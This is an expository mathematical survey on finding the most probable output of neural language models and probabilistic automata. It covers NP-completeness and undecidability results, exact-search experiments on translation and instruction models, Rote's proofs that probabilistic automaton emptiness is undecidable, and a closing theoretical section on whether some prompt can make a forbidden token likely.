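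The preprint gives the length of the decisive strings as $n$, but the network needs one more update to count the constraints. The strings therefore have $n+1$ bits, and the last bit has no effect. With this correction, a string's probability and the threshold are

$$R(x) = \left(\frac{1-\delta}{2}\right)^{n+1}\frac{d+1}{k+2}, \qquad c = \left(\frac{1-\delta}{2}\right)^{n+1}\frac{k}{k+2}.$$

The string's probability exceeds $c$ exactly when $d = k$, meaning that all constraints hold. The probability of a string of any other length includes the factor $\delta$, which is small enough to keep that probability below $c$.

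For example, the constraints $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ and $-x_1 - x_2 \le -1$ together require exactly one of the variables to be 1. The assignment 01 satisfies both, so the network stops with probability 3/4, and the strings 010 and 011 each have a probability of about 0.094. The assignment 00 satisfies only the first constraint, and each of its strings has a probability of about 0.0625, which is also the threshold. The exact termination probabilities require logits that are logarithms, most of which are irrational. A network with rational weights can only approximate these probabilities, but closely enough to distinguish the two cases.

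The preprint's abstract also claims that the problem is APX-hard. This would mean that no family of polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the highest probability arbitrarily closely unless P = NP. The argument is that the highest probability is proportional to one more than the largest number of constraints that can hold together, and this number is hard to approximate. The published abstract claims only NP-completeness, and the published paper makes no claim about APX.

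The published proof by Chen and colleagues starts from 3-SAT instead. Its network reads the values of $m$ variables, checks the formula, and makes the end marker likely only if those values satisfy it. The marker's position is chosen so that the relevant strings have $m+2$ bits, and the threshold is $3^{-(m+4)}$.

This construction supports a stronger conclusion than the APX claim, although Chen and colleagues do not draw it. If the formula has a solution, some string has a probability of about $2^{-(m+2)}$. If it has none, the empty string is the most probable, with a probability below $e^{-2(m+4)}$. For 20 variables, these values are about 2 in 10 million and less than 2 in $10^{21}$. Their ratio grows exponentially with $m$, so a polynomial-time algorithm that estimated the highest probability to within any constant factor could decide 3-SAT.

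Both results are compatible with the prefix search because their thresholds are exponentially small. With 100 variables, the threshold $c$ in the first proof is below $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$, so the bound of $1/c$ prefixes per length allows more prefixes than any computer could check. But $c$ takes only about a hundred binary digits to write down, so the input grows slowly as $c$ shrinks. If $c$ is fixed at 0.001 and the length is at most polynomial in the network's size, the number of prefixes is also at most polynomial, and the search is fast. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the most probable string when all the strings are extremely improbable.

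Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove a similar theorem for the class of models, of any architecture, that have short descriptions and whose next-token probabilities a program can compute exactly in polynomial time. The model in their proof writes $m$ random bits and stops immediately if the bits satisfy a given formula. Otherwise it writes one of two filler tokens, chosen at random, and then stops. A satisfying string then has probability $2^{-m}$, and every other string has half that probability. The threshold is again exponentially small. The problem remains hard if the string must end at a prescribed position or, for verse, contain a prescribed number of syllables. Because the theorem covers the whole class, it does not show that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce the construction.

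### Why automata behave differently

In a deterministic generating automaton, the most probable string corresponds to the most probable path from the start to a stop. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find this path in polynomial time. It needs to store only the most probable path to each state, because the probability of any continuation depends only on that state.

In a nondeterministic automaton, a string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that produce it, so the most likely path does not always produce the most likely string. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives an example in which the most likely path has probability 0.4 and produces $b$, but $c$ has a total probability of 0.6.

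The thesis *Parsing Inside-Out* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a hidden Markov model gives any string of a given length at least a given probability. This proof also reduces from 3-SAT. Each string lists a true condition from each clause, then the values of the variables. Each hidden path checks one clause. A string that passes every check receives probability from every path, and no other string receives as much. As in the proofs for networks, the probability threshold is exponentially small.

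Chen and colleagues call their NP-completeness result surprising because a recurrent network is deterministic, so the difficulty cannot come from summing over paths. It arises because different prefixes usually lead to different hidden states. Dijkstra's algorithm can discard one of two prefixes that reach the same state, but no two prefixes reach the same state in a network whose state stores the whole text.

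| Model | Does some string have a probability above $c$? |
|---|---|
| Any ReLU network | Undecidable |
| Consistent ReLU network | Decidable, but with no computable bound on the length of the most probable string |
| Consistent ReLU network, strings of polynomial length | NP-complete |
| Deterministic generating automaton | Decidable in polynomial time |
| Nondeterministic generating automaton or hidden Markov model | NP-complete |

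All the automata in the table generate strings. The corresponding question is undecidable for accepting automata, whose string probabilities need not add up to one.

### Exact search in trained models

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to show that translation systems often gave their highest probability to an empty translation. The search began with a translation found by beam search and used its probability as the initial threshold. It then explored prefixes depth-first, dropping each one as soon as its probability fell below the threshold, and raised the threshold whenever it found a more probable translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, but the search could discard almost all of them.

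For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, a transformer's most probable German translation was the empty string. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences when it kept ten prefixes, and for 53.6% when it kept a hundred. These misses improved the translations. On BLEU, which scores similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100, beam search with ten prefixes scored 30.3, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1.

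A recurrent LSTM system also had an empty best translation for 47.7% of the sentences. Long sentences were the worst affected, and almost all of those above 40 tokens had an empty best translation. On a subset of the test sentences, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0.

Stahlberg and Byrne note that their method relies on probabilities falling as a prefix grows, not on consistency. That is enough to justify discarding prefixes, but the search also has to end, which it does for their models because LSTMs and transformers with a softmax output are always consistent. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) describes the problem as unsolvable for general recurrent networks and the method as suited to consistent models, which is closer to what the theorems imply.

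Label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately makes a model less certain of the correct token, partly explains the empty translations. According to the 2020 paper, label smoothing lowers the probability of each token in a correct translation by about 5 percentage points. Over 40 tokens, this reduces the probability of the whole translation by a factor of at least 7, while the empty translation requires only one prediction.

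The most probable string can nevertheless be very rare. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports an experiment that drew 1,000 translations for each input directly from the models' distributions. On text similar to the training data, the empty string appeared for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the inputs, depending on the model, and for those inputs it appeared 1.2 times on average. If the empty string is the most probable translation and has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, then no translation has a probability above 0.01.

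*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains the rarity with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion, and a typical sequence contains about 80 heads.

Better training would not necessarily remove bad modes (a mode is the most probable output). Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show this with an imagined set of $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples is replaced by one of ten bad texts, chosen at random, each bad text has probability $\varepsilon/10$ and each good one has $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$. The bad texts are then more probable than any good one when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $7.9\cdot 10^{-30}$, even in a model that has learned the distribution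 perfectly. With only 20 good texts, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1/3, because the probability would be divided among fewer good texts and each would have more of it.

Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters by reducing the memory it needs. They gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it that were. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. LLaMA's most probable response also often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder for "no output" in 46 cases.

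The same researchers also searched for the most probable output of a given length from a translation model and a story-writing model. These outputs were almost always fluent when the length allowed a complete sentence. The researchers stopped at 12 tokens because longer strings are less probable, so finding them requires a lower threshold and too much computation.

The newest of these searches, *BEAVER*, has run on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To compute its bounds, it looks for every response whose probability exceeds a tolerance. For continuations of toxic prompts, the tolerance was 0.001 and the maximum length was 32 tokens. The general bound of 999 prefixes per length would allow about 32,000 extensions. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search used 511 on average and reached its limit of 2,500 on only 4 of 300 prompts.

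To save time, the program also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, with a total probability of about 1% in most cases, and counted them as unresolved. A discarded response could therefore have a probability above 0.001, but not above 0.01. Wadhwa and colleagues expect the search to need more computation for longer responses and for models that spread their probability over more continuations, and they leave longer responses for future work.

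## The emptiness problem for probabilistic automata

An accepting probabilistic automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random between finitely many states. If it has $d$ states, each letter $a$ has a $d \times d$ matrix $M_a$, whose row $i$ contains the probabilities of moving from state $i$ to each of the states when the automaton reads $a$. No entry is negative and every row adds up to 1, which makes the matrix stochastic. A row vector $\pi$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and a column vector $f$ has a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other state. After reading the word $w_1 \dots w_m$, the automaton is in an accepting state with probability

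$$\pi \, M_{w_1} M_{w_2} \cdots M_{w_m} f.$$

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic automaton's probability of accepting a word stays at or below a given cut-point $\lambda$ for every word. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no algorithm can do this. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) surveys the known proofs and notes that the problem is undecidable for every fixed cut-point strictly between 0 and 1.

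A two-state example appears in the 1963 paper with which Michael Rabin began the study of these automata. It reads words of zeros and ones, starts in state 1 and accepts in state 2:

$$M_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi = (1, 0), \qquad f = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the words 01, 10 and 11, the probabilities of the two states change as follows:

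$$\begin{aligned} 01:&\quad (1,0) \to (1,0) \to (\tfrac12,\tfrac12) \\ 10:&\quad (1,0) \to (\tfrac12,\tfrac12) \to (\tfrac34,\tfrac14) \\ 11:&\quad (1,0) \to (\tfrac12,\tfrac12) \to (\tfrac14,\tfrac34) \end{aligned}$$

The second entry of the final vector is the acceptance probability, so the automaton accepts 01 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4 and 11 with probability 3/4. If the cut-point is 1/2, only 11 passes, because a string's acceptance probability must exceed the cut-point.

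The acceptance probability is the word read backwards as a binary fraction, so 110 gives 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. The automaton has only two states, but their probabilities record every letter it has read (apart from zeros at the start of the word), much as a single neuron with exact arithmetic can store a whole text. A word of $n$ ones has an acceptance probability of $1 - 2^{-n}$, so for every cut-point below 1, some word has a higher one. The emptiness problem is therefore easy for this automaton.

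### Accepting words and generating strings

The acceptance probabilities of 01, 10 and 11 add up to 1.5, and those of the 1,024 words of length ten add up to 511.5. These sums can exceed one because the automaton reads each word in a separate run, so a high acceptance probability for one word does not lower the others. A generating automaton instead writes the string itself and produces at most one string per run, so the probabilities of all strings add up to at most one.

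This is why we can add up probabilities until too little is left for any other string when we study generating automata and consistent networks, but not accepting automata. An accepting automaton's total can grow without limit, so checking a list of words never rules out the rest. We also can't discard unlikely prefixes, because an accepting automaton may give a longer word a higher probability. The two-state automaton accepts 10 with probability 1/4 but 101 with probability 5/8. Discarding prefixes works for generated strings because the probability of generating a given prefix is at least that of generating any string that begins with it.

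Whether some word passes the cut-point is still semi-decidable, as it is for networks. The comparison is simpler here because acceptance probabilities are fractions, which a program can compare exactly with a rational cut-point.

Kiefer's construction for hidden Markov models turns an accepting automaton into one that generates random words and ends them with a special token if the original automaton accepts. With two letters, a word $w$ followed by this token has a probability of $(1/4)^{|w|}$ times half the acceptance probability of $w$, where $|w|$ is the length of $w$. For the two-state automaton, this is about 0.023 for the word 11 but only about 5 in 10 million for a word of ten ones, even though the longer word has a higher acceptance probability. Reproducing the emptiness problem would therefore require a threshold that shrinks as the generated strings get longer. Only finitely many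 strings can pass a fixed threshold, and finding the most probable string is NP-complete rather than undecidable.

Chen and colleagues translate the halting problem directly into a recurrent network, as do Marzouk and de la Higuera. The published undecidability proofs for these networks do not use the emptiness theorem. The emptiness problem is still related to the best string problem, because both involve finding a word whose weight passes a threshold.

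Questions about ReLU language models and the emptiness problem are hard for different reasons. A ReLU network can carry out a Turing machine's steps in its hidden state, so it can run the machine while reading a text that repeats one token. An accepting automaton only multiplies a vector by one of finitely many matrices at each step. In the proofs of the emptiness theorem, the word therefore has to contain the solution to an undecidable puzzle, and the automaton only checks it. These proofs need at least two letters. Nobody has proved the emptiness problem undecidable for a single letter, but an algorithm for that case would solve the Skolem problem, a long-standing open question about whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches 0.

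### Post's correspondence problem

Rote, in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2025), uses the Post correspondence problem. An instance is a finite list of word pairs $(v_1, w_1), \dots, (v_k, w_k)$. The task is to decide whether some nonempty sequence of these pairs, with repetitions allowed, has first words that concatenate to the same string as its second words.

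Suppose that pair 1 is $(a, ab)$ and pair 2 is $(ba, a)$. The sequence 1, 2 is a solution, because the first words give $a \cdot ba = aba$ and the second words give $ab \cdot a = aba$. The sequence 2, 1 is not, because it gives $baa$ and $aab$. If the second word were longer than the first in every pair, no solution could exist. But no algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether it has a solution.

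The standard proof translates the halting problem into word pairs, chosen so that the joined words have to spell out a Turing machine's configurations in order. The text from the second words stays one configuration ahead of the text from the first words, and the two can match only if the machine halts. A solution therefore contains the record of a complete computation.

According to Rote, Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that five pairs are enough for undecidability, but the proof contains a mistake, which Rote corrects. The pair that is supposed to end every solution uses a block of four ones, and Neary wrongly claims that this block cannot occur elsewhere in the text. The proof works if the block is replaced with a string of ones long enough not to occur elsewhere.

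### Testing whether two words are equal

To check a proposed solution, an automaton must detect whether two words are equal. Rote codes the letter $a$ as the digits 11 and $b$ as 12, then puts "0." in front to make a decimal number, so the word $aba$ becomes 0.111211. No coded word ends in a zero, so different words always give different numbers. Codes that allow a final zero would not guarantee this, because 0.1 and 0.10 are equal.

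For two coded words $v$ and $w$, let

$$T(v,w) = -(0.v - 0.w)^2 + \frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99},$$

where $|v|$ is the number of digits in $v$. This number is positive exactly when $v = w$. If both words are 11, the difference is 0 and only the second term remains:

$$T(11, 11) = \frac{10^{-4}}{99} = \frac{1}{990{,}000} \approx 0.00000101$$

If $v$ is 11 and $w$ is 12, the two numbers differ by 0.01, and the square of this difference is far larger than the second term:

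$$T(11, 12) = -0.0001 + \frac{1}{990{,}000} = -\frac{98}{990{,}000} \approx -0.000099$$

If the words are equal, the square is 0 and $T$ is positive. If they are different, the square must exceed the second term. The two terms are closest when one word continues the other, as with 11 and 1111. Their numbers differ by 0.0011, whose square is 0.00000121, only slightly more than the second term, 0.00000101. For longer words of this kind, both terms shrink together, so the comparison is always between at least 0.0121 and 0.010101…, multiplied by the same power of ten. If neither word continues the other, they differ at some pair of digits, where one has 11 and the other 12. The numbers then differ by more than $10^{-|v|}/2$, whose square far exceeds the second term.

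The second term is needed because the negative square alone is at most 0, even for equal words, and an automaton accepts a word only if its probability exceeds the cut-point. Since $T$ is never exactly 0, Rote's construction works the same whether the probability must exceed the cut-point or only reach it.

### Carrying the test through a matrix product

An automaton reads a sequence of pair numbers, one per letter, and has to compute $T$ for the joined words. This works because joining words acts linearly on a few numbers. If $v'$ follows $v$, then

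$$0.vv' = 0.v + 10^{-|v|} \cdot 0.v'$$

and the square of this number is

$$(0.vv')^2 = (0.v)^2 + 2 \cdot 10^{-|v|} \cdot 0.v \cdot 0.v' + 10^{-2|v|} (0.v')^2.$$

Both right-hand sides are linear in 1, $0.v'$ and $(0.v')^2$, with coefficients that depend only on $v$. These coefficients form a matrix:

$$M(v) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.v & 10^{-|v|} & 0 \\ (0.v)^2 & 2 \cdot 10^{-|v|} \cdot 0.v & 10^{-2|v|} \end{pmatrix}$$

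Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the joined word, so $M(v)M(v') = M(vv')$. For $M(11)M(12)$, the second entry in the first column is $0.11 + 0.01 \cdot 0.12 = 0.1112$. The third is $0.0121 + 0.0022 \cdot 0.12 + 0.0001 \cdot 0.0144 = 0.01236544$, which is the square of 0.1112.

The test needs the same information about the second word, and also the product $0.v \cdot 0.w$, which appears when one multiplies out $(0.v - 0.w)^2$. Rote therefore uses a $6 \times 6$ matrix $A(v,w)$, whose first column contains 1, $0.v$, $(0.v)^2$, $0.w$, $(0.w)^2$ and $0.v \cdot 0.w$. These matrices obey the same rule for joined words. The test is then

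$$(0, 0, -1, 0, -1, 2) \, A(v,w) \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -\tfrac{1}{99} \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = T(v,w).$$

The first entry of the column vector selects the six numbers, which the row vector combines into $-(0.v-0.w)^2$. The entry $-1/99$ selects $10^{-2|v|}$ from the third row of the matrix and adds the small positive term. Rote gets the same result by changing coordinates so that the column vector becomes $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$, which corresponds to a single accepting state.

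For the list with the pairs $(a, ab)$ and $(ba, a)$, the automaton has two letters, 1 and 2. After the letter 1, the coded words are 11 and 1112, and $T$ is about $-0.00000043$. After 1 followed by 2, both coded words are 111211, and $T$ is $10^{-12}/99$, which is positive. For any sequence of pairs, multiplying the corresponding matrices gives a positive result exactly when the sequence solves the puzzle.

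### Turning the numbers into probabilities

The row vector has negative entries and the rows of the matrices do not add up to 1, so they do not yet define a probabilistic automaton. General theorems by Paavo Turakainen show how to convert such a system into a probabilistic automaton with two additional states. Rote adds only one, using the following steps.

A change of coordinates makes every column of each matrix add up to 1 without changing the result of the test. Rote chose the numbers so that the entries of the new row vector add up to 0. A seventh state then makes every row add up to 1 as well. Its column may contain negative entries, as low as $-5$, and the automaton's test does not use it.

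To remove the negative entries, Rote mixes each resulting matrix $C_i$ with the matrix $J$, whose 49 entries are all 1/7:

$$D_i = 0.99\,J + 0.01\,C_i$$

Every entry of $D_i$ is between about 0.09 and 0.15, so $D_i$ is a stochastic matrix. Multiplying a row vector by $J$ spreads the vector's total evenly over the seven states. The total starts at 0, and multiplying by $C_i$ keeps it at 0 because each row of $C_i$ sums to 1. The part with $J$ therefore contributes nothing at any step. Each letter only multiplies the result by another factor of 0.01, which does not change its sign.

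The row vector still contains negative entries, none of them as low as $-2$. Adding 2 to each entry and dividing by 14 gives a probability distribution. The added part is the same for all seven states and remains so at every step because the columns of $D_i$ add up to 1. It contributes exactly 1/7 to the acceptance probability, so after $m$ letters, this is

$$\frac17 + \frac{0.01^m}{14} \, T(v,w).$$

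The automaton accepts a sequence of pairs with probability above 1/7 if and only if the two joined words are equal. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem, except that the empty sequence also makes both words equal but does not count as a solution.

Rote deals with this by using lists in which every solution must begin with a particular pair and use it only once. He multiplies the starting distribution by that pair's matrix in advance and then removes the matrix. The automaton starts as if it had already read the first pair, so even an empty input corresponds to a non-empty sequence.

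### One automaton for every instance

Applying this construction to Neary's five pairs, written backwards so that the special pair comes first, gives an automaton with four matrices and seven states. The automaton accepts at most one word, so the emptiness problem remains undecidable even under the promise that at most one word passes the cut-point.

Rote can keep all the matrices fixed by using another list of pairs. Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed lists of seven pairs, and Vesa Halava, Tero Harju and Mika Hirvensalo noticed in 2007 that only the first pair has to vary from one instance to the next. Since Rote includes the first pair in the starting distribution, the six remaining matrices are always the same. So there is a single automaton with seven states and six letters for which no algorithm can decide, from the seven starting probabilities, whether some word passes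 the cut-point 1/7. The abstract of Rote's published paper gives five letters, but the theorem and its proof give six.

The universal recurrent network similarly has fixed weights, and its starting state contains the program. Rote's earlier survey used a universal Turing machine to construct a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 letters. Nobody has yet written out the six matrices of the smaller automaton. Rote suggests writing them out as an exercise, which would require tracing Matiyasevich and Sénizergues's proof back to its origins.

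Writing each letter as a short code word reduces the number of letters to two. For four letters, the code words $b$, $ab$, $aab$ and $aaa$ are enough. The automaton must track whether it has read zero, one or two $a$'s of the current code word, so five of the original six states become three states each. The system never leaves the sixth state, so that state needs no copies. This makes 16 states, and the conversion to probabilities adds two more.

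Rote also considers automata in which each state has an output value between 0 and 1, the probability of accepting if the word ends there. For these automata, six states are enough to make the emptiness problem undecidable. The smallest cases he proves undecidable are the following.

| States | Letters | Cut-point | What varies between instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1/7 | Matrices and starting distribution |
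| 7 | 6 | 1/7 | Starting distribution |
| 18 | 2 | 1/18 | Matrices and starting distribution |
| 28 | 2 | 1/28 | Starting distribution |
| 6, with output values | 4 | Any between 0 and 1 | Matrices and output values |
| 6, with output values | 5 | Any between 0 and 1 | Output values |

Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the emptiness problem is decidable for automata with two states. The problem is open for three to five states, and for six states without output values. Rote thinks his method cannot go below six dimensions, because it needs six numbers to join pairs of words and compare them by a quadratic formula.

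### A wide gap between the two answers

The acceptance probabilities in this proof are all extremely close to the cut-point. In the example with the solution 1, 2, the seven-state automaton accepts the solution with probability 1/7 plus about $7 \cdot 10^{-20}$. The emptiness problem may therefore seem undecidable only because it depends on such small differences.

Anne Condon and Richard Lipton ruled this out in 1989. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, they translate a machine into an automaton that accepts some word with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ if the machine halts, and accepts every word with probability below $\varepsilon$ if it does not. Rote presents their proof with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

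One proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable uses a two-counter machine, which has finitely many states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step, the machine can test whether a counter is zero and raise or lower it by one. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute whatever Turing machines can, so their halting problem is undecidable, as it is for Turing machines.

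A word can record a computation, with each counter written as a block of repeated symbols. If the machine is in state $q$ and its counters hold 2 and 3, the record for that step is $00111q$. An ordinary finite automaton can check that the record starts and ends correctly and that the states follow the machine's rules. It cannot check that a counter has the right value at the next step, because this requires comparing two blocks that can be arbitrarily long.

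The probabilistic automaton compares them by a contest between two players, D for "different" and S for "same". To compare a block of $i$ symbols with a block of $j$ symbols, the automaton tosses four fair coins repeatedly:

- D tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second.
- S tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in both blocks.

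A coin is lucky if it lands heads every time. The verdict is "different" if only D has a lucky coin and "same" if only S has one. Otherwise there is no verdict. The automaton only has to track which coins have landed tails, so it does not need to count the tosses.

If the blocks are equally long, each coin has $2i$ tosses, and both verdicts are equally likely. If the blocks have 10 and 22 symbols, the red coin has only 20 tosses, while the blue and green coins have 32 each. D then has a lucky coin with probability at least $2^{-20}$, and S with probability at most $2 \cdot 2^{-32} = 2^{-31}$. The verdict "different" is therefore at least $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as likely as "same". This advantage would be smaller if the lengths differed by less, so the automaton also tracks the difference modulo 12 and returns "different" at once if the difference is not a multiple of 12.

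The automaton runs such a contest for every comparison in the record. It counts the whole record as correct if every verdict is "same" and as incorrect if every verdict is "different". Almost always, neither outcome occurs. For the record of a genuine halting computation, the two outcomes are equally likely. For any other record, "different" is 2,048 times as likely as "same" in at least one comparison, and "same" is not the more likely verdict in any of them, so "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

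Since a clear outcome is rare, the input has to repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts as soon as it counts one copy as correct, and rejects if it first counts ten as incorrect or reaches the end of the input. If the machine halts and the word consists of enough copies of the genuine record, the chance of ten "incorrect" results before a "correct" one is $1/2^{10}$, so the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record in the input is false, so the automaton rejects with probability at least $(2048/2049)^{10}$, or about 0.995.

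Rote estimates that a computation with $m$ steps requires about $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ copies, which is about $8 \cdot 10^{60}$ for only ten steps. This does not affect the theorem because the words may have any length.

It follows that no algorithm can estimate the supremum of an automaton's acceptance probabilities with a guaranteed error below 1/2. Always answering 1/2, whatever the automaton, achieves the best possible guarantee, because the error is then at most 1/2.

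The gap concerns only the highest acceptance probability, so individual words can still have acceptance probabilities inside it. For example, a word with slightly too few copies of the record may have an acceptance probability near 1/2. Rabin proved in 1963 that if all of an automaton's acceptance probabilities are at least some fixed distance from a cut-point, then an ordinary finite automaton, without randomness, can recognise the set of words accepted with probability above the cut-point.

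The number of states in the Condon–Lipton automata depends on the machine and can be very large. In 2010, Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj showed how to widen the gap of any automaton, including small ones. Their construction turns an automaton $A$ with $d$ states into one with $2d+3$ states and two additional letters. Rote (2024) gives a proof for arbitrary cut-points in the longer preprint of his paper, and this proof also corrects an oversight in earlier versions.

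Suppose $A$ has the cut-point 1/2. The new automaton processes its input in rounds of $n$ words for $A$. At the start of each round, it tosses a coin. On heads, it accepts if $A$ accepts all $n$ words, and on tails, it rejects if $A$ rejects all of them. Otherwise, it goes on to the next round. If $A$ accepts every word with probability at most 1/2, no round is more likely to end in acceptance than in rejection, so the new automaton accepts with probability at most 1/2.

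Now suppose $A$ accepts some word with probability 0.51. If a round consists of 300 copies of this word, acceptance is $(0.51/0.49)^{300}$, or about 163,000, times as likely as rejection. Most rounds end without a decision, but with enough rounds the new automaton almost certainly accepts. In the other case, a biased coin can lower the bound of 1/2 to any desired level. The method turns Rote's automaton, which has six states and four letters, into one with 15 states, six letters and a gap as wide as Condon and Lipton's. The matrices are then no longer fixed, because they depend on the original starting distribution and output values.

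### How the theorem came to have the wrong author

Many papers credit the emptiness theorem to Azaria Paz, whose book on probabilistic automata appeared in 1971. According to Rote, the proof there is a condensed version of Nasu and Honda's, and Paz acknowledges them in the notes at the end of the chapter, though with the wrong year. Their proof uses a long series of lemmas to show that probabilistic automata can recognise more and more complicated sets of words. Paz's version uses Post's correspondence problem without naming it.

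Claus published a much simpler version in a German textbook, also in 1971. It uses the two-state automaton from the beginning of this section. One copy processes the first words of the pairs and another the second words, so that their acceptance probabilities $\phi$ and $\psi$ are binary fractions that represent the joined words. Several automata can then be combined to compare the two numbers, by means of the identity

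$$\tfrac12\,\phi\psi + \tfrac14(1-\phi^2) + \tfrac14(1-\psi^2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14(\phi-\psi)^2.$$

The combined automaton obtains the left-hand side by choosing one of three tasks at random, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the first task, it runs both copies and accepts if both accept, which has probability $\phi\psi$. In the second, it runs two independent copies for the first words and accepts unless both accept. The third does the same for the second words. The overall acceptance probability is 1/2 if the joined words are equal and lower if they are not. As in Rote's later proof, a tiny additional probability brings solutions above the cut-point. Every step corresponds directly to a random choice, but the automaton needs 15 states, or 13 after merging states that behave alike.

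In 1981, Claus gave a second proof using products of integer matrices, to find small undecidable cases. His automaton had nine states and nine letters, and with Neary's later result five letters are enough. The paper fell into obscurity, and in 2000 Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis complained that the published literature contained no complete proof of the emptiness theorem. Blondel and Vincent Canterini rediscovered Claus's approach in 2003 and reduced the number of states for a two-letter alphabet from 65 to 46. Hirvensalo reduced it to 25 in 2007.

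Condon and Lipton needed their version for a theorem about interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little memory questions a powerful prover. They took the contest between two players from Rūsiņš Freivalds, who had studied automata that can move back and forth over their input. Freivalds claimed in 1981 that the emptiness problem for those automata was undecidable, but he only hinted at a proof, and Rote could not reconstruct it.

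Researchers have since used the emptiness theorem to prove other problems undecidable. For example, Blondel and Tsitsiklis used it to prove that no algorithm can decide whether the joint spectral radius of a finite set of matrices exceeds 1. The joint spectral radius measures how fast products of these matrices can grow. Rote became interested in the subject through a related question about growth rates in combinatorics.

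## Whether some prompt makes a forbidden token likely

A prompt is text that a user supplies and a language model reads before it generates anything. It corresponds to the input word of an accepting automaton, which is also chosen by someone outside the machine. The automaton computes the probability of accepting its input word, and the model computes a probability for each token that could follow the prompt. Suppose a developer wants a token $x$ never to be likely. The all-prompts question is to decide, given a network, the token $x$ and a number $c$, whether there is a prompt after which the probability of $x$ coming next is above $c$.

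No algorithm can decide this question for all recurrent networks with exact arithmetic. It remains undecidable for consistent networks whose hidden states stay within fixed bounds, although the best string problem is decidable for these networks.

### Each prompt has its own distribution

The algorithm for the best string problem can stop because the probabilities of all strings in a consistent model add up to one. Next-token probabilities, however, add up to one after each prompt separately, so $x$ could have a probability of 0.999 after every prompt, or after only one prompt that is a billion tokens long. However many prompts a program has checked, the results don't limit the probability of $x$ after the others.

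The probability of the prompt itself doesn't matter either. If a model gives each token of a 30-token prompt a probability of 1/3, the prompt has a prefix probability of $3^{-30}$, or about 5 in $10^{15}$. Texts sampled from the model would almost never begin with this prompt, but a user can simply type it. If the question were instead whether some prompt followed by $x$ has a prefix probability above $c$, the prefix search would answer it for every consistent network.

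### A proof from the halting signal

The halting signal gives a quick proof that this question is undecidable, though Chen and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The proof uses the network that simulates a Turing machine $M$, with two tokens, $a$ and $x$. Both tokens have the same effect on the hidden state, so the state depends only on the prompt's length. The logits of $a$ and the end marker are always 0, and the logit of $x$ is $20h - 10$, where $h$ is the halting signal.

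If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the logit of $x$ is 10 after every prompt of $T$ tokens, and its probability is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+2)$, or about 0.9999. After any other prompt, the logit is −10 and the probability is about 0.00002. Some prompt therefore makes $x$ likely if and only if $M$ halts. The logits are bounded, so the network is consistent, and its neurons only take values in a fixed range.

This proof requires a network that can run a Turing machine by itself. The emptiness theorem leads to the same conclusion with far fewer neurons and a much simpler update.

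### An automaton inside the hidden state

The following construction does not come from a published paper. It starts from an accepting automaton with $d$ states, matrices $M_a$, starting distribution $\pi$, accepting vector $f$ and a rational cut-point $\lambda$. The network's tokens are the automaton's letters and the forbidden token $x$.

The network has one ReLU unit for every pair of a letter $a$ and a state $j$. Each letter thus has a block of $d$ units. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, arranged units in this way for automata that generate text. When the network reads the token $w_t$, each unit takes the value

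$$h_t(a,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{b,i} h_{t-1}(b,i)\, M_a(i,j) - [w_t \neq a]\right),$$

where $[w_t \neq a]$ is 1 if the token differs from $a$ and 0 if it is $a$. This is an update of the kind that Chen and colleagues allow. The weight from unit $(b,i)$ to unit $(a,j)$ is $M_a(i,j)$, whatever $b$ is, and the bias is −1 or 0, depending on the token. All these numbers are rational.

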